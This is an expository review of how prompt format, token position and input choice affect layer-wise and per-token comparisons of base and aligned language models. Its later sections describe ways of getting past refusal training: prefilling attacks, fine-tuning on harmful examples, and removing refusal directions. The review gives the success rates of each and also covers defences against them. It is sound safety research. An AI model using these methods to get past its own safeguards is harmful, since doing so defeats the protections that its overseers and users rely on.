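# How prompt format, token position and input choice affect layer maps of alignment training

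## What a layer map measures, and the choices behind it

A layer map is a curve or table that gives one number for each layer of a language model. Researchers use layer maps to find where alignment training acts. They compare the model before and after that training, layer by layer, and look for layers that stand out. The number may measure how much the two versions differ at a layer, or how much the layer matters to behaviour that the training produced, such as refusing harmful requests. With a reliable map, engineers would know which layers to monitor, retrain or leave alone. But published maps do not always agree, and the layer that stands out can depend on which prompts and tokens a researcher chose to measure.

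### Models, layers and tokens

The base model is the model before alignment training. Its developers trained it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it will continue any text it receives. The aligned model, which many papers call the chat or instruct model, is the same network after further training on instructions, human preferences or safety.

Both models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers (32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Alignment training normally doesn't change the number of layers or how text is split, so layer 12 of one model corresponds directly to layer 12 of the other. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) relies on this correspondence to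 compare Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct version.

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, the activation of token i after layer ℓ is

xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ − 1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

where a comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and m from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. A change that training makes in an early layer carries forward in this running total. Two models can therefore differ at layer 25 because of something that happened at layer 10.

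A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Attending to later tokens would reveal the answer, so a mask prevents it. Information about a request can therefore reach the tokens after the request but not those before it, and only the last token of a prompt can draw on the whole prompt.

### The chat template

Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template is the fixed text and special tokens that turn this sequence into a conversation by marking who is speaking. Templates differ even between closely related models, and two chat models built from the same Mistral-7B base use different markers. The table below shows a short question in the format that Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation prescribes, with the special tokens described in words.

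| Part of the sequence, in order | Region | What its activations can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Marker for the start of the text; system message ("You are a helpful assistant"); header naming the user as speaker | Opening of the template | Nothing of the question |
| "What is the capital of France?" | Instruction | The question up to the current token |
| Marker for the end of the user's turn; header naming the assistant as speaker; blank line | Template region | The whole question |
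| The model's reply | Response | The whole question and the reply so far |

The readout position is the token or set of tokens at which a researcher takes a measurement. Leong and colleagues use "template region" only for the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the response, because the opening of the template comes before the instruction and so can't carry information about it. For the base model, Meta prescribes only the start marker followed by the text. The last token before the reply is therefore a question mark in the base model's prompt and a blank line in the aligned model's. A researcher comparing the two models "just before the answer" has to decide whether to treat these as the same position.

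### Three families of measure

The most direct comparison looks only at the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) compared the weight matrices of eight pairs of base and instruct models. For each matrix, Wang divided the Frobenius norm of the difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norm of the base matrix. Averaging over a layer's matrices gives one number per layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 291 stored weight arrays had changed, but the relative change was between 0.04 and 0.05 in every layer, so the map is almost flat. The calculation uses no prompts, templates or tokens, so the same two models always give the same map. However, weights can change without changing what a layer does. Wang shuffled the internal units of one MLP in the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B in a way that preserved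 its output exactly, up to rounding. The cosine similarity between its weights and those of the instruct model, where 1 means the same direction, fell from about 1.000 to about 0.002.

Measures of activation similarity or distance compare the two models' activations at each layer on the same text, for instance by the angle or straight-line distance between them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works on a whole set of inputs. It measures how similar the activations for each pair of inputs are within each model, then compares the two patterns of similarity. A score of 1 means that the patterns match. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied CKA to the base model OLMo2-32B and its version after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example replies. The score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer.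 They used benchmark texts and averaged over all tokens in each text, but do not state whether the prompts carried a chat template.

Activation distance shows that an activation changed, but not whether the output depends on the change. Activation patching tests this by replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another run and recording how far some measure of the output moves. The second run can use a different prompt in the same model, as in the work of Leong and colleagues, or the same text in the other model. Chaudhury (2025) did the latter in *Alignment Is Localized*, copying activations one layer at a time from the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version. The study measured how much this changed the strength with which the model favoured a preferred reply over a rejected one, on 80 pairs of replies. Like activation distance, patching always needs an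 input, and the researcher must also choose at which tokens to replace activations and at which tokens to read the output.

These families can single out different layers of the same model. Zhao and colleagues found the largest activation differences near the output, and the largest weight changes were also there in a fine-tuning run of their own. Exchanging blocks of weights between the two models instead pointed to the middle layers, though only by small margins, such as 0.003 on a multiple-choice knowledge test. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied models tuned for single tasks such as translation and found only a weak correlation between how much a layer had changed and how much it contributed to the task.

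### The weights on inputs and positions

An activation distance or a patching effect belongs to one layer, one position and one input. A layer map has room for one number per layer, so the researcher has to combine the rest. The general form is

D(ℓ) = Σₓ q(x) · Σₚ w(p) · d(ℓ, p, x)

Here d(ℓ, p, x) is the difference or effect at layer ℓ, at position p, on input x. The weights w(p) and q(x) set how much each position and each input count. The researcher chooses both weights, because the two models don't determine them.

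The choice of how to weight token positions is easy to overlook when the weights are uniform. Li and colleagues measure changes in attention patterns, averaging over all positions in each text and then over all test texts. Because every text counts equally, a token in a short text counts for more than a token in a long one. Pooling all the tokens first would have given a different average. Chaudhury's activation distances, in contrast, put all the weight on the final token.

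Some measures fit the formula only loosely. Zhao and colleagues average the vectors before comparing the models. This applies w one step earlier, so opposite changes at different tokens can cancel. In patching, the effect of replacing several tokens at once may not equal the sum of the effects of replacing each one separately.

Input weights can also be negative. To isolate the part of a difference that is specific to harmful requests, a researcher measures on harmful prompts and subtracts the same measurement on benign ones, so q is positive for harmful prompts and negative for benign ones. Such an input contrast can rank the layers quite differently from an average over the same prompts, because a layer that changed equally on both groups scores zero.

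The formula has no separate symbol for the chat template, so the same request with and without the template counts as two different inputs, with different token positions available for weighting.

How much these choices matter in practice has to be tested, and sometimes they matter very little. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the layers of LLaMA2-7B-Chat whose activations differ most from those of neighbouring layers were much the same whichever test set supplied the inputs. That comparison was between layers of one model, though, and the difference between a base model and an aligned one could still vary with the input.

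### An invented example

Suppose that a base model and its aligned version differ on harmful prompts by the following invented amounts, and that the difference is the same for all tokens of the same kind.

| | Template tokens | Response tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Late layer | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A researcher who reads only the template tokens finds 0.60 against 0.30 and concludes that the middle layer changed most. A second researcher averages over 4 template tokens and 96 response tokens:

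Middle layer: (4 × 0.60 + 96 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.072

Late layer: (4 × 0.30 + 96 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.204

The late layer now leads by almost three to one. Only w has changed; the models, prompts and distance are the same.

To find where the order flips, let t be the total weight on template tokens, which leaves 1 − t for the response. The layers tie when 0.60t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.30t + 0.20(1 − t), which simplifies to 0.45t = 0.15, so t is one third. The late layer scores higher when template tokens carry less than a third of the weight. If every token counts equally and there are four template tokens, the layers tie when the response has eight tokens. The middle layer would therefore rank first in a study that used five response tokens, and the late layer in one that used fifty, even if neither team gave the cut-off much thought.

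The order of the middle and late layers can flip only because the middle layer leads by 0.30 at template tokens but trails by 0.15 at response tokens. If it led at every position, it would also lead in any average over positions.

### Confounds, artefacts and real dependence

Both researchers in the example treated the two models alike, but real comparisons often do not. This can introduce a confound, which is something that differs between the models along with alignment training, so that the comparison cannot separate their effects. A common confound is prompt format, when the aligned model gets its chat template and the base model gets plain text.

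*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares the instruct and base versions of Qwen3-1.7B on introspective prompts. The word "experience" had a rate of 35% for the instruct version and 15% for the base version. But the instruct model had chat-formatted prompts and the base model had raw ones, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison "conflates post-training with chat-template handling". Giving both models the template would not easily fix this, because the base model produced gibberish when its prompt contained the special tokens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* removes part of the problem. Its base model still gets plain text and its instruct model gets the template, but one comparison uses the same phrasing for both, so phrasing cannot explain the difference between them.

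Prompt format and token position can change a layer map a lot. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much each MLP shifts a model towards refusal words over compliance words, subtracting the shift on benign prompts from the shift on harmful ones. Across 18 pairs of models, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23.01% of the positive effect in base models and 63.86% in aligned models. But they read the aligned models just before the answer, with the chat template, and the base models at the last token of the input. For six pairs, they then gave both models the same plain-text prompt and read both at the final colon. The total effect was still larger in the aligned model in all six pairs, but the last quarter's share was larger in only two. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 25.41% in the base model to 22.60% in the aligned one.

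The original late-layer shift may have been a measurement artefact, a pattern produced by the procedure rather than by training. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) contains an example of such an artefact, though in text encoders rather than chat models. Its method uses CKA to compare each layer's input and output at one special token per text, and scores the layer as important when the two are dissimilar. Before the first layer, that token has the same vector in every text. CKA subtracts the mean, which left only zeros, so the similarity came out at zero and the first layer scored close to the maximum. Including or omitting that layer in fine-tuning changed performance by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. An input contrast at the opening tokens of a chat template would fail in a related way. Those tokens come before the request, so the contrast would be zero at every layer, whatever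 training had done.

Alternatively, the effect of a layer may really depend on token position. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that breaks the activations of a base model and a chat model into features and identifies those that only the chat model has. Of these, 40% are active mainly on template tokens. If much of the effect of alignment training occurs at those tokens, a map from template tokens should differ from a map over the whole response, and averaging the two would hide a real difference. In the invented example, the effect does depend on position, so the first researcher's measurement was sound, and the conclusion would be wrong only if it left out the words "at template tokens".

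The shift that Weng and colleagues found may have come partly from reading the two models at different tokens in different formats. Or training may have concentrated refusal in the late layers only for the setting that the template creates, which plain text removes. Weng and colleagues favour the second explanation, and results from Llama-3.1-8B give it some support. With the template, the aligned model's effect rose mainly in the late layers, whichever of four word lists defined refusal and compliance. On plain text, its effect peaked at 58% of the model's depth. The weights were identical, so training cannot account for that move. But the format and the measured token changed together, so either could be responsible.

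## Output comparisons along the response

The effect of token position is easiest to see in the models' outputs, because comparing outputs doesn't require choosing a layer. At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A researcher can feed the same prompt and reply to a base model and its aligned version, then compare the two sets of probabilities at every position. Plotting the differences along the response shows where alignment training changed the model's next-token predictions.

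### Scoring a fixed response

The researcher fixes the reply in advance, because two models writing freely would soon be continuing different texts. At each position, both models receive the same preceding tokens, even where one would have chosen a different token. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let cₜ be the prompt plus the reply before position t, and let A and B be the probabilities from the aligned and base models. Then

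D(t) = Σᵥ A(v | cₜ) · log [ A(v | cₜ) / B(v | cₜ) ]

where v runs over the vocabulary. Suppose, to invent a case, that only two tokens can open a reply. The aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the base model gives the reverse. D is then 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log (1/9), or about 1.76 with natural logarithms. Two tokens later, after "I cannot", the aligned model might give "help" 0.9 and the base model 0.8, and D drops to about 0.04. Neither model changed between the two positions. The text so far had simply made a refusal the likely continuation for both.

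The curve therefore depends on whose reply the researcher uses. If the aligned model wrote the reply, the curve shows how far the base model would follow it. A harmful answer from elsewhere instead shows what the aligned model would do in a situation it seldom gets into by itself.

### Shifted tokens in ordinary replies

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced this analysis as "token distribution shift" in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They gave 1,000 queries to an aligned model, which always chose its most probable next token. At each position in the reply, they gave the base model the query and the preceding tokens, and checked where the aligned model's token ranked among the base model's predictions. A position counted as unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

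For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share is slightly above the 5% to 7% that the paper gives for its three pairs of 7B models (the other two were Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct). The shifted tokens were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", while most factual content was at unshifted positions. KL divergence fell over the course of the reply. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked on average among the base model's top five.

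Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that alignment training mostly teaches style, but the fall along the reply is weaker evidence for that than it looks. By the twentieth token, the base model has received nineteen tokens of an assistant's answer, which already reveal the style. In one of their examples, the base model could give the correct answer once the text began "Thank you for asking! The". Ranks also don't reflect some changes. If training raises the top token's probability from 0.4 to 0.95, the position still counts as unshifted.

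Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a later variant to study refusals in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions safely, then compared its probabilities along those answers with the base model's, averaging the difference for each vocabulary token over all positions. The ten tokens that gained most included "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". When they raised the scores of the top 50 tokens at every step in Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. With the same boost to random tokens, the rate was 35.0%. A small set of tokens can evidently steer the whole reply, but an average over positions can't show whether those tokens matter only at the start.

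### Harmful answers and the per-token curve

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the KL divergence between base and aligned models at each token of harmful answers. They generated the answers with a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, using 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI safety benchmark, and compared Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B with its instruct version. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. In describing this result, they give the context only as the instruction and the answer so far, and don't say how they formatted the prompt for the base model.

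They called the pattern shallow safety alignment and supported it with behavioural tests. With no forced opening, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions. When they forced its reply to begin "I cannot fulfill", the rate fell to 5.4%. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 2.7%. So a base model can already continue a refusal when the first words are supplied.

Conversely, in a prefilling attack, where the model's reply starts with the first tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful output in 42.1% of cases with five such tokens and 57.0% with 40. Most of this effect came from the first five tokens, which fits the KL curve. Yet 43% of the replies were still not harmful after 40 harmful tokens. The base model might also have produced no harmful output in some of those cases, but the figure gives no reason to treat training's effect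 on later tokens as exactly zero.

Qi and colleagues tested the importance of the opening tokens more directly by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Standard fine-tuning raised the model's rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate rose to only 4.6% with a penalty that kept the model's token probabilities close to their original values, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly after that.

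They also changed the training data so that some refusals began partway through a harmful answer. Each new example consisted of a harmful instruction, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Half the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions. Afterward, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens of harmful answers. This rise alone doesn't show whether the model became safer or less safe, because KL divergence measures only how much the outputs differ. Tests with prefilling attacks showed that it became safer, as their success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40.

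### Harm and the gradient

Ordinary training uses whole replies, so it is not obvious why it should change mainly their openings. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derived an answer from the gradient, the vector that tells the training procedure how to adjust each weight. The derivation assumes a function Harm(y) that gives every complete reply y a score between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

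λ · E[Harm(y)] + KL divergence from the base model

where E is the average over replies that the model itself writes, and λ sets how heavily harm counts.

Two quantities matter at each position. The expected harm hₜ is the average harm of all the ways in which the model might finish the reply, given its first t tokens. The score function, ∇ log P(yₜ | cₜ), is the rate at which the log-probability of the token at position t changes with each weight. Young proves that

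∇ E[Harm(y)] = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ , ∇ log P(yₜ | cₜ) ) ]

The proof starts from the standard identity that the gradient of average harm is the average product of harm and the sum of the score functions. Young then splits the harm of a reply into its overall average plus the change in expected harm at each token. The score function at position t averages to zero given the earlier tokens, so changes in expected harm before t drop out. Changes after t average to zero given the tokens up to t, so they drop out too. Only the change at t is left, and its average product with the score function is the covariance.

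Numbers make this easier to see. Suppose the next token is either "Sure", with probability 0.6 and expected harm 0.9, or "Sorry", with probability 0.4 and expected harm 0.1. Treat the raw score of "Sure", before the model converts scores into probabilities, as the only weight. The score function is then 0.4 for "Sure" and −0.6 for "Sorry", and the covariance is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.192

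Training will lower the probability of "Sure". Suppose that, far into a dangerous recipe, the model chooses between two wordings, again with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, but the expected harm is 0.9 for both. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 × (−0.6) = 0, so this choice contributes nothing to the gradient.

Young defines the harm horizon as the point after which no token can change the harm score. The harm gradient is small wherever the choice of token makes little difference to expected harm, and it is exactly zero beyond the horizon. If λ is small and each position has its own adjustable parameters, the KL divergence at each position follows the same pattern.

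Real transformers use the same weights at every position, so a change that training makes for the first token can also alter the output at the hundredth. An appendix covers this case. KL divergence late in the response may be above zero, but the change there should be unrelated to harm, and the model should be no more likely than the base model to return to a refusal.

The theorem assumes a harm horizon and derives what follows, so it doesn't establish that harm in real replies is determined early. It also assumes a fixed harm score that depends only on the finished text, and it treats one prompt and one turn of conversation at a time. Nor does it directly match the curve it is meant to explain, because its formula averages over the model's own replies, whereas Qi and colleagues measured KL divergence along answers that an aligned model rarely begins. Training would have little effect on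 such answers even without a harm horizon, because the model seldom produces them during training.

### Weak late gradients and confident continuations

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute the pattern to position itself. They argue that late tokens depend on longer contexts, so their gradients weaken as they pass back through attention. They add that early tokens receive gradient from more terms of the loss than late tokens do, because they affect every later prediction.

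The first half of this argument is doubtful for transformers, because the loss at token 200 passes back through the same number of layers as the loss at token 2. The second half avoids that problem, but a falling KL curve can't confirm it, since the fall is what the argument is meant to explain. On HEx-PHI prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 near the twentieth. A separate comparison of harmful and benign prompts paired the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained from an earlier base model, so some of the difference in that comparison may have nothing to do with alignment training.

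Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, look instead at how predictable each token already is. Autoregressive consistency is their term for a model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. They assume that after some position the base model gives each next token of a training reply a probability above 1 − ε, with ε close to zero. Such tokens leave little to learn, because in supervised fine-tuning the gradient on the correct token's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The gradient has size 0.95 for the first token of a refusal if its probability is 0.05, and 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 0.99. They prove that, under this assumption, both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, leave late positions close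 to the base model.

Their own measurements don't meet the assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the start of both refusals and harmful answers, but they describe values around 0.5, not near 1. They present this as a softer version of the same tendency. With ε at 0.5, however, their limit on the gradient, proportional to √(2ε), is so loose that any model would satisfy it. The measurements support the claim that models learn less from late tokens, but not that they learn almost nothing from them.

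All three accounts explain a curve that starts high and falls, so that curve can't decide between them. They differ in less usual cases.

| | Young | Bach and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a token's gradient is weak | It cannot change the expected harm | It comes late in the reply | The base model already finds it likely |
| Training covered | Minimising average harm over the model's own replies | All token-by-token training | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
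| Refusal or compliance comes late | Strong gradient at that point | Strongest gradient still at the opening | Strong gradient there if the deciding token is unlikely |
| An unlikely but harmless word comes late | No direct gradient from harm | Weak gradient | Strong gradient |

Recovery examples test the third row because they put an unlikely refusal after as many as 100 harmful tokens. The model learned such refusals from only 256 sets, which is evidence against any strict limit set by position alone. Qi and colleagues also measured the loss and the gradient at each position while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers. Both were largest at the first few tokens, where the aligned model gives a harmful answer the lowest probability. Lyu and colleagues would expect this result, but an effect of position alone would also produce it.

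### Training that moves or spreads the effect

The concentration seems to depend on the training data. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on the same harmful prompts and refusals in two ways, once with each refusal directly after the prompt and once with 50 tokens of a harmful answer in between. They then started the models' replies with 100 harmful tokens. The model trained on immediate refusals went on to produce harmful output in 84.3% of cases, so the extra safety training had made little difference. The model trained on delayed refusals did so in 20.9% of cases.

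Even then, the model had not learned to refuse from every position. When Lyu and colleagues inserted 100 harmful tokens at a random point in a refusal, the second model continued with harmful text in 34.3% of cases. A third model, trained on such insertions, did so in 5.9%.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to move the decision to comply or refuse later in the response. Their chat models first assess the user's intent, then state the decision in one line, then reply. One version of the reward checked the decision line and required only that some reply follow it. Under the same instructions, the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. If position alone explained the divergence, the peak would be at the opening. The result fits Young well, because the training format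 makes the decision line close to a harm horizon. It doesn't rule out predictability as the cause, because a reply that follows an explicit decision to refuse is also easy to predict.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the DPO loss and the preference pairs but ordered the pairs from easy to hard, trained in three stages, and used the model from each stage as the reference for the next. They measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies. Unlike KL divergence, this measure shows whether a token became more or less likely. Averaged over three models, the reduction at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged schedule.

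The 3.3 figure for standard DPO is the more surprising one. With natural logarithms, it corresponds to a 27-fold drop in probability, at positions where shallow alignment should have had little effect. Standard DPO also cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on LLaMA-3-8B from 88.2% to 41.6%, and the new schedule cut it to 29.1%. These results are hard to reconcile with Young's statement that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality". One likely reason is that DPO trains directly on complete unsafe replies, including their late tokens, whereas Young's formula averages over replies that the model writes itself. These experiments started from chat models with their refusals removed, so they provide little evidence about how the original alignment training was distributed.

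The new schedule increased the total reduction over all measured positions, up to token 128, about threefold, and the reduction at positions 20 to 100 by a factor of 2.7. On these averages, it strengthened the effect across the measured positions without spreading it more evenly.

Training for models that reason before they answer can produce a flatter curve. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high KL divergence throughout both the reasoning and the final answer on safety prompts, and very low divergence on general prompts. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models on replies that give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why. They then removed the refusal direction, a direction in activation space that affects whether a model refuses. The retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused 92.7% of harmful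 requests, compared with 20.7% for the original. They did not set out to measure KL divergence by position, but such replies would be a good test of where it peaks. Young's account predicts a peak where the response becomes a refusal, several sentences in, while Bach and colleagues' account predicts one at the first words.

The concentration on early tokens thus depends on the data and the objective. Ordinary refusal training tends to produce it because ordinary refusals come at the start of a response, and the data rarely show a model turning back partway through. In Young's theory, adding a penalty for failing to turn back from harmful text restores a gradient at every position. In one version of the result, the penalty adds a fixed amount β to the log-odds of a token that starts a refusal. If the base model gives such tokens a probability of 1%, a β of 5 raises it to about 60%.

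### What an average over the response contains

A layer map averaged over a whole response gives little weight to the opening tokens. When Qi and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat how to break into a house, its refusal was 325 tokens long, so the first five would carry only 1.5% of the weight.

An average over a whole response can come mostly from the later tokens, even when the models differ most at the start. As a rough illustration based on values that Bach and colleagues report, suppose KL divergence is 1.8 for each of the first five tokens of a 100-token reply and 0.5 for each of the other 95. The early tokens add 9 to the total and the later ones add 47.5, so the later tokens account for 84% of the average. If differences in activations follow a similar pattern, a layer map averaged over the response mainly describes the continuation of a reply and only slightly the choice to refuse.

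Much of the later difference may also be unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* (2026) sorted the tokens at which a student model and its teacher diverged during safety training into classes. The classes the paper treats as critical to safety made up 29.0% of the tokens and 48.3% of the KL divergence. Just over half of the divergence was therefore on function words and other tokens the paper counts as stylistic noise. This comparison was between a student and its teacher, not a base model and its aligned version, but the same mixture probably affects both kinds of comparison.

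The results also depend on how much of the response is analysed. *SafeSteer* (2026) selects safety tokens by comparing probabilities along a response, and as the analysed response gets longer, the selection extends from the opening of a refusal into the explanation. Position is also confounded with wording, since "I" and "Sorry" tend to come first. To separate the two, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) takes the average divergence for each token type and subtracts the amount expected from the positions where it occurs. A layer study could make the same correction before attributing a difference to early positions.

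Differences between prompts can distort the curve even more. Ma and colleagues also compared their untrained model under the assess-and-decide instructions with the same weights under an ordinary prompt. The outputs diverged sharply at the first token and stayed apart. Only the prompt differed, yet the curve might easily be mistaken for evidence of deep alignment. A comparison that gives the aligned model a chat template and the base model plain text runs the same risk.

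Output curves cannot show which layer is responsible for a gap between two models, whatever the prompt, so two pairs of models could have identical KL curves and quite different layer maps. The probabilities at each position depend on every layer and on activations at earlier tokens. A large gap at the first word of a reply could therefore start in any layer, including at template tokens before the reply begins. There could also be large internal differences behind a small gap at the fiftieth word, if later layers cancel them or they affect only later words. Young suggests that a "representation horizon" inside the model might correspond to the harm horizon in the text, but leaves this as a conjecture.

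## Experiments that change the prompt format

Base and aligned models have no natural prompt format in common, because an aligned model learned to answer inside its chat template and a base model learned mainly from ordinary documents. Researchers comparing them have to choose a format for each, and the choice can affect both the size of the difference between the models and the layers where it appears.

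### Why no format is neutral

If both models receive the chat template, their input is identical, but the template's special tokens may have been rare in the base model's training data. A model learns a starting vector for each token, and the vector for a rare token may be nearly arbitrary. Later tokens can attend to the template, so their activations may be affected too. The two models' activations may then differ partly because the base model hasn't learned to process the template, and this difference would appear in a layer map as an effect of alignment training.

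If both models receive plain text, the difference between them may look smaller than it is. The aligned model learned to behave as an assistant inside the template, and without it may partly go back to continuing text like a base model. This dependence on the template can also be a security weakness, because refusals learned in one format may be less reliable in another. Giving each model its usual format avoids both problems, but the models then differ in prompt format as well as training.

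A compromise is a plain dialogue format, with "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" before the reply. It needs no special tokens, and base models were probably trained on many dialogues laid out this way. However, the labels may lead the base model to imitate an assistant, and some assistants in its training text refuse requests.

Base models differ in how well they cope with a chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish. The older and smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B base model handles its chat markers without trouble, while the Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeats the instruction or writes nonsense. Pretraining data may explain some of this. Qwen2's developers report mixing instruction data into pretraining, and they may have done the same for Qwen1.5. *Steering grids* also suggests first showing the base model a few example exchanges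 in a matching format, but did not try this.

### Refusals by base models

In an early test of base models in 2024, a team of interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Both versions of Qwen1.5-0.5B received the same chat template. The Gemma 2 9B base model received a modified template, with "assistant" in place of "model" and added colons. For LLaMA 1 7B and its chat version, Vicuna, the team used Vicuna's dialogue format without its usual system message, which describes a helpful and polite assistant.

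On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%, so the ability to refuse did not come entirely from alignment training. Some of it may have come from ChatGPT-written text in the pretraining data, but LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were usually short and blunt, unlike Vicuna's long moral explanations.

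The team left out Vicuna's system message so that the base model could not pick up the assistant's role from it. A follow-up check with Pythia 12B, another older base model, suggests this was the right choice. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with only "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, and 100% with the Vicuna system message. The prompt alone caused this 87-point rise, which is about twice the average gap between the base and chat models.

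Many of Pythia's replies were "incompetent refusals", in which it wrote that it did not understand or could not help, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that it had become good at recognising harm. Even without the system message, it often wrote nonsense. The result comes without a refusal rate for harmless requests, so Pythia might have refused those too.

### Refusal directions in both models

The same team tested whether base and chat models refuse in similar ways. They computed refusal directions from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Adding such a direction to the base models' activations made the models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, including when the direction came from the chat model. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. In LLaMA 1, adding a direction worked but removing it did not. The write-up doesn't list which layers or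 tokens the directions came from.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer the other way, from the base model to the chat model. They computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, tried every layer and token position, and kept the most effective direction for each model. The best layer was the same for both models in each pair: layer 11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Gemma-2-9B and 13 for Qwen1.5-0.5B. Each chat model received its official template. The table gives the chat models' refusal rates.

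| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen1.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format for the base model | "User:" and "Assistant:" | Chat markers with altered wording | Chat markers |
| Token read in the base model | Fourth from last | Last | Last |
| Token read in the chat model | Last | Last | Last |
| Harmful requests, no change | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Harmful requests, chat direction removed | 1% | 0% | 4% |
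| Harmful requests, base direction removed | 95% | 87% | 13% |
| Harmless requests, chat direction added | 100% | 75% | 68% |
| Harmless requests, base direction added | 8% | 9% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that alignment training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. This is compatible with the 2024 result, because a direction from the chat model can work in the base model even if the reverse transfer fails.

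However, their results also suggest that a mismatch in prompt format between the base and chat models could account for some of the apparent change in direction, which they did not test. Transfer was best for Qwen, where both models received the same kind of markers. Removing the base direction cut the Qwen chat model's refusals to 13%, almost as low as removing its own. Transfer was worse for Gemma, whose base model received altered markers, and removing the base direction had the least effect in Llama, whose base model received no markers. This is an inference from only three pairs. Qwen is also the smallest model and may have seen instruction data in pretraining, either of which could also help explain its better transfer.

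Readout position may add to the mismatch in Llama. Given the format, the fourth token from the end of the base model's prompt is probably the last token of the request, whereas the last token of the chat model's prompt belongs to the template. Models can represent harmfulness at one token and refusal at a neighbouring one, so the two directions may partly capture different things.

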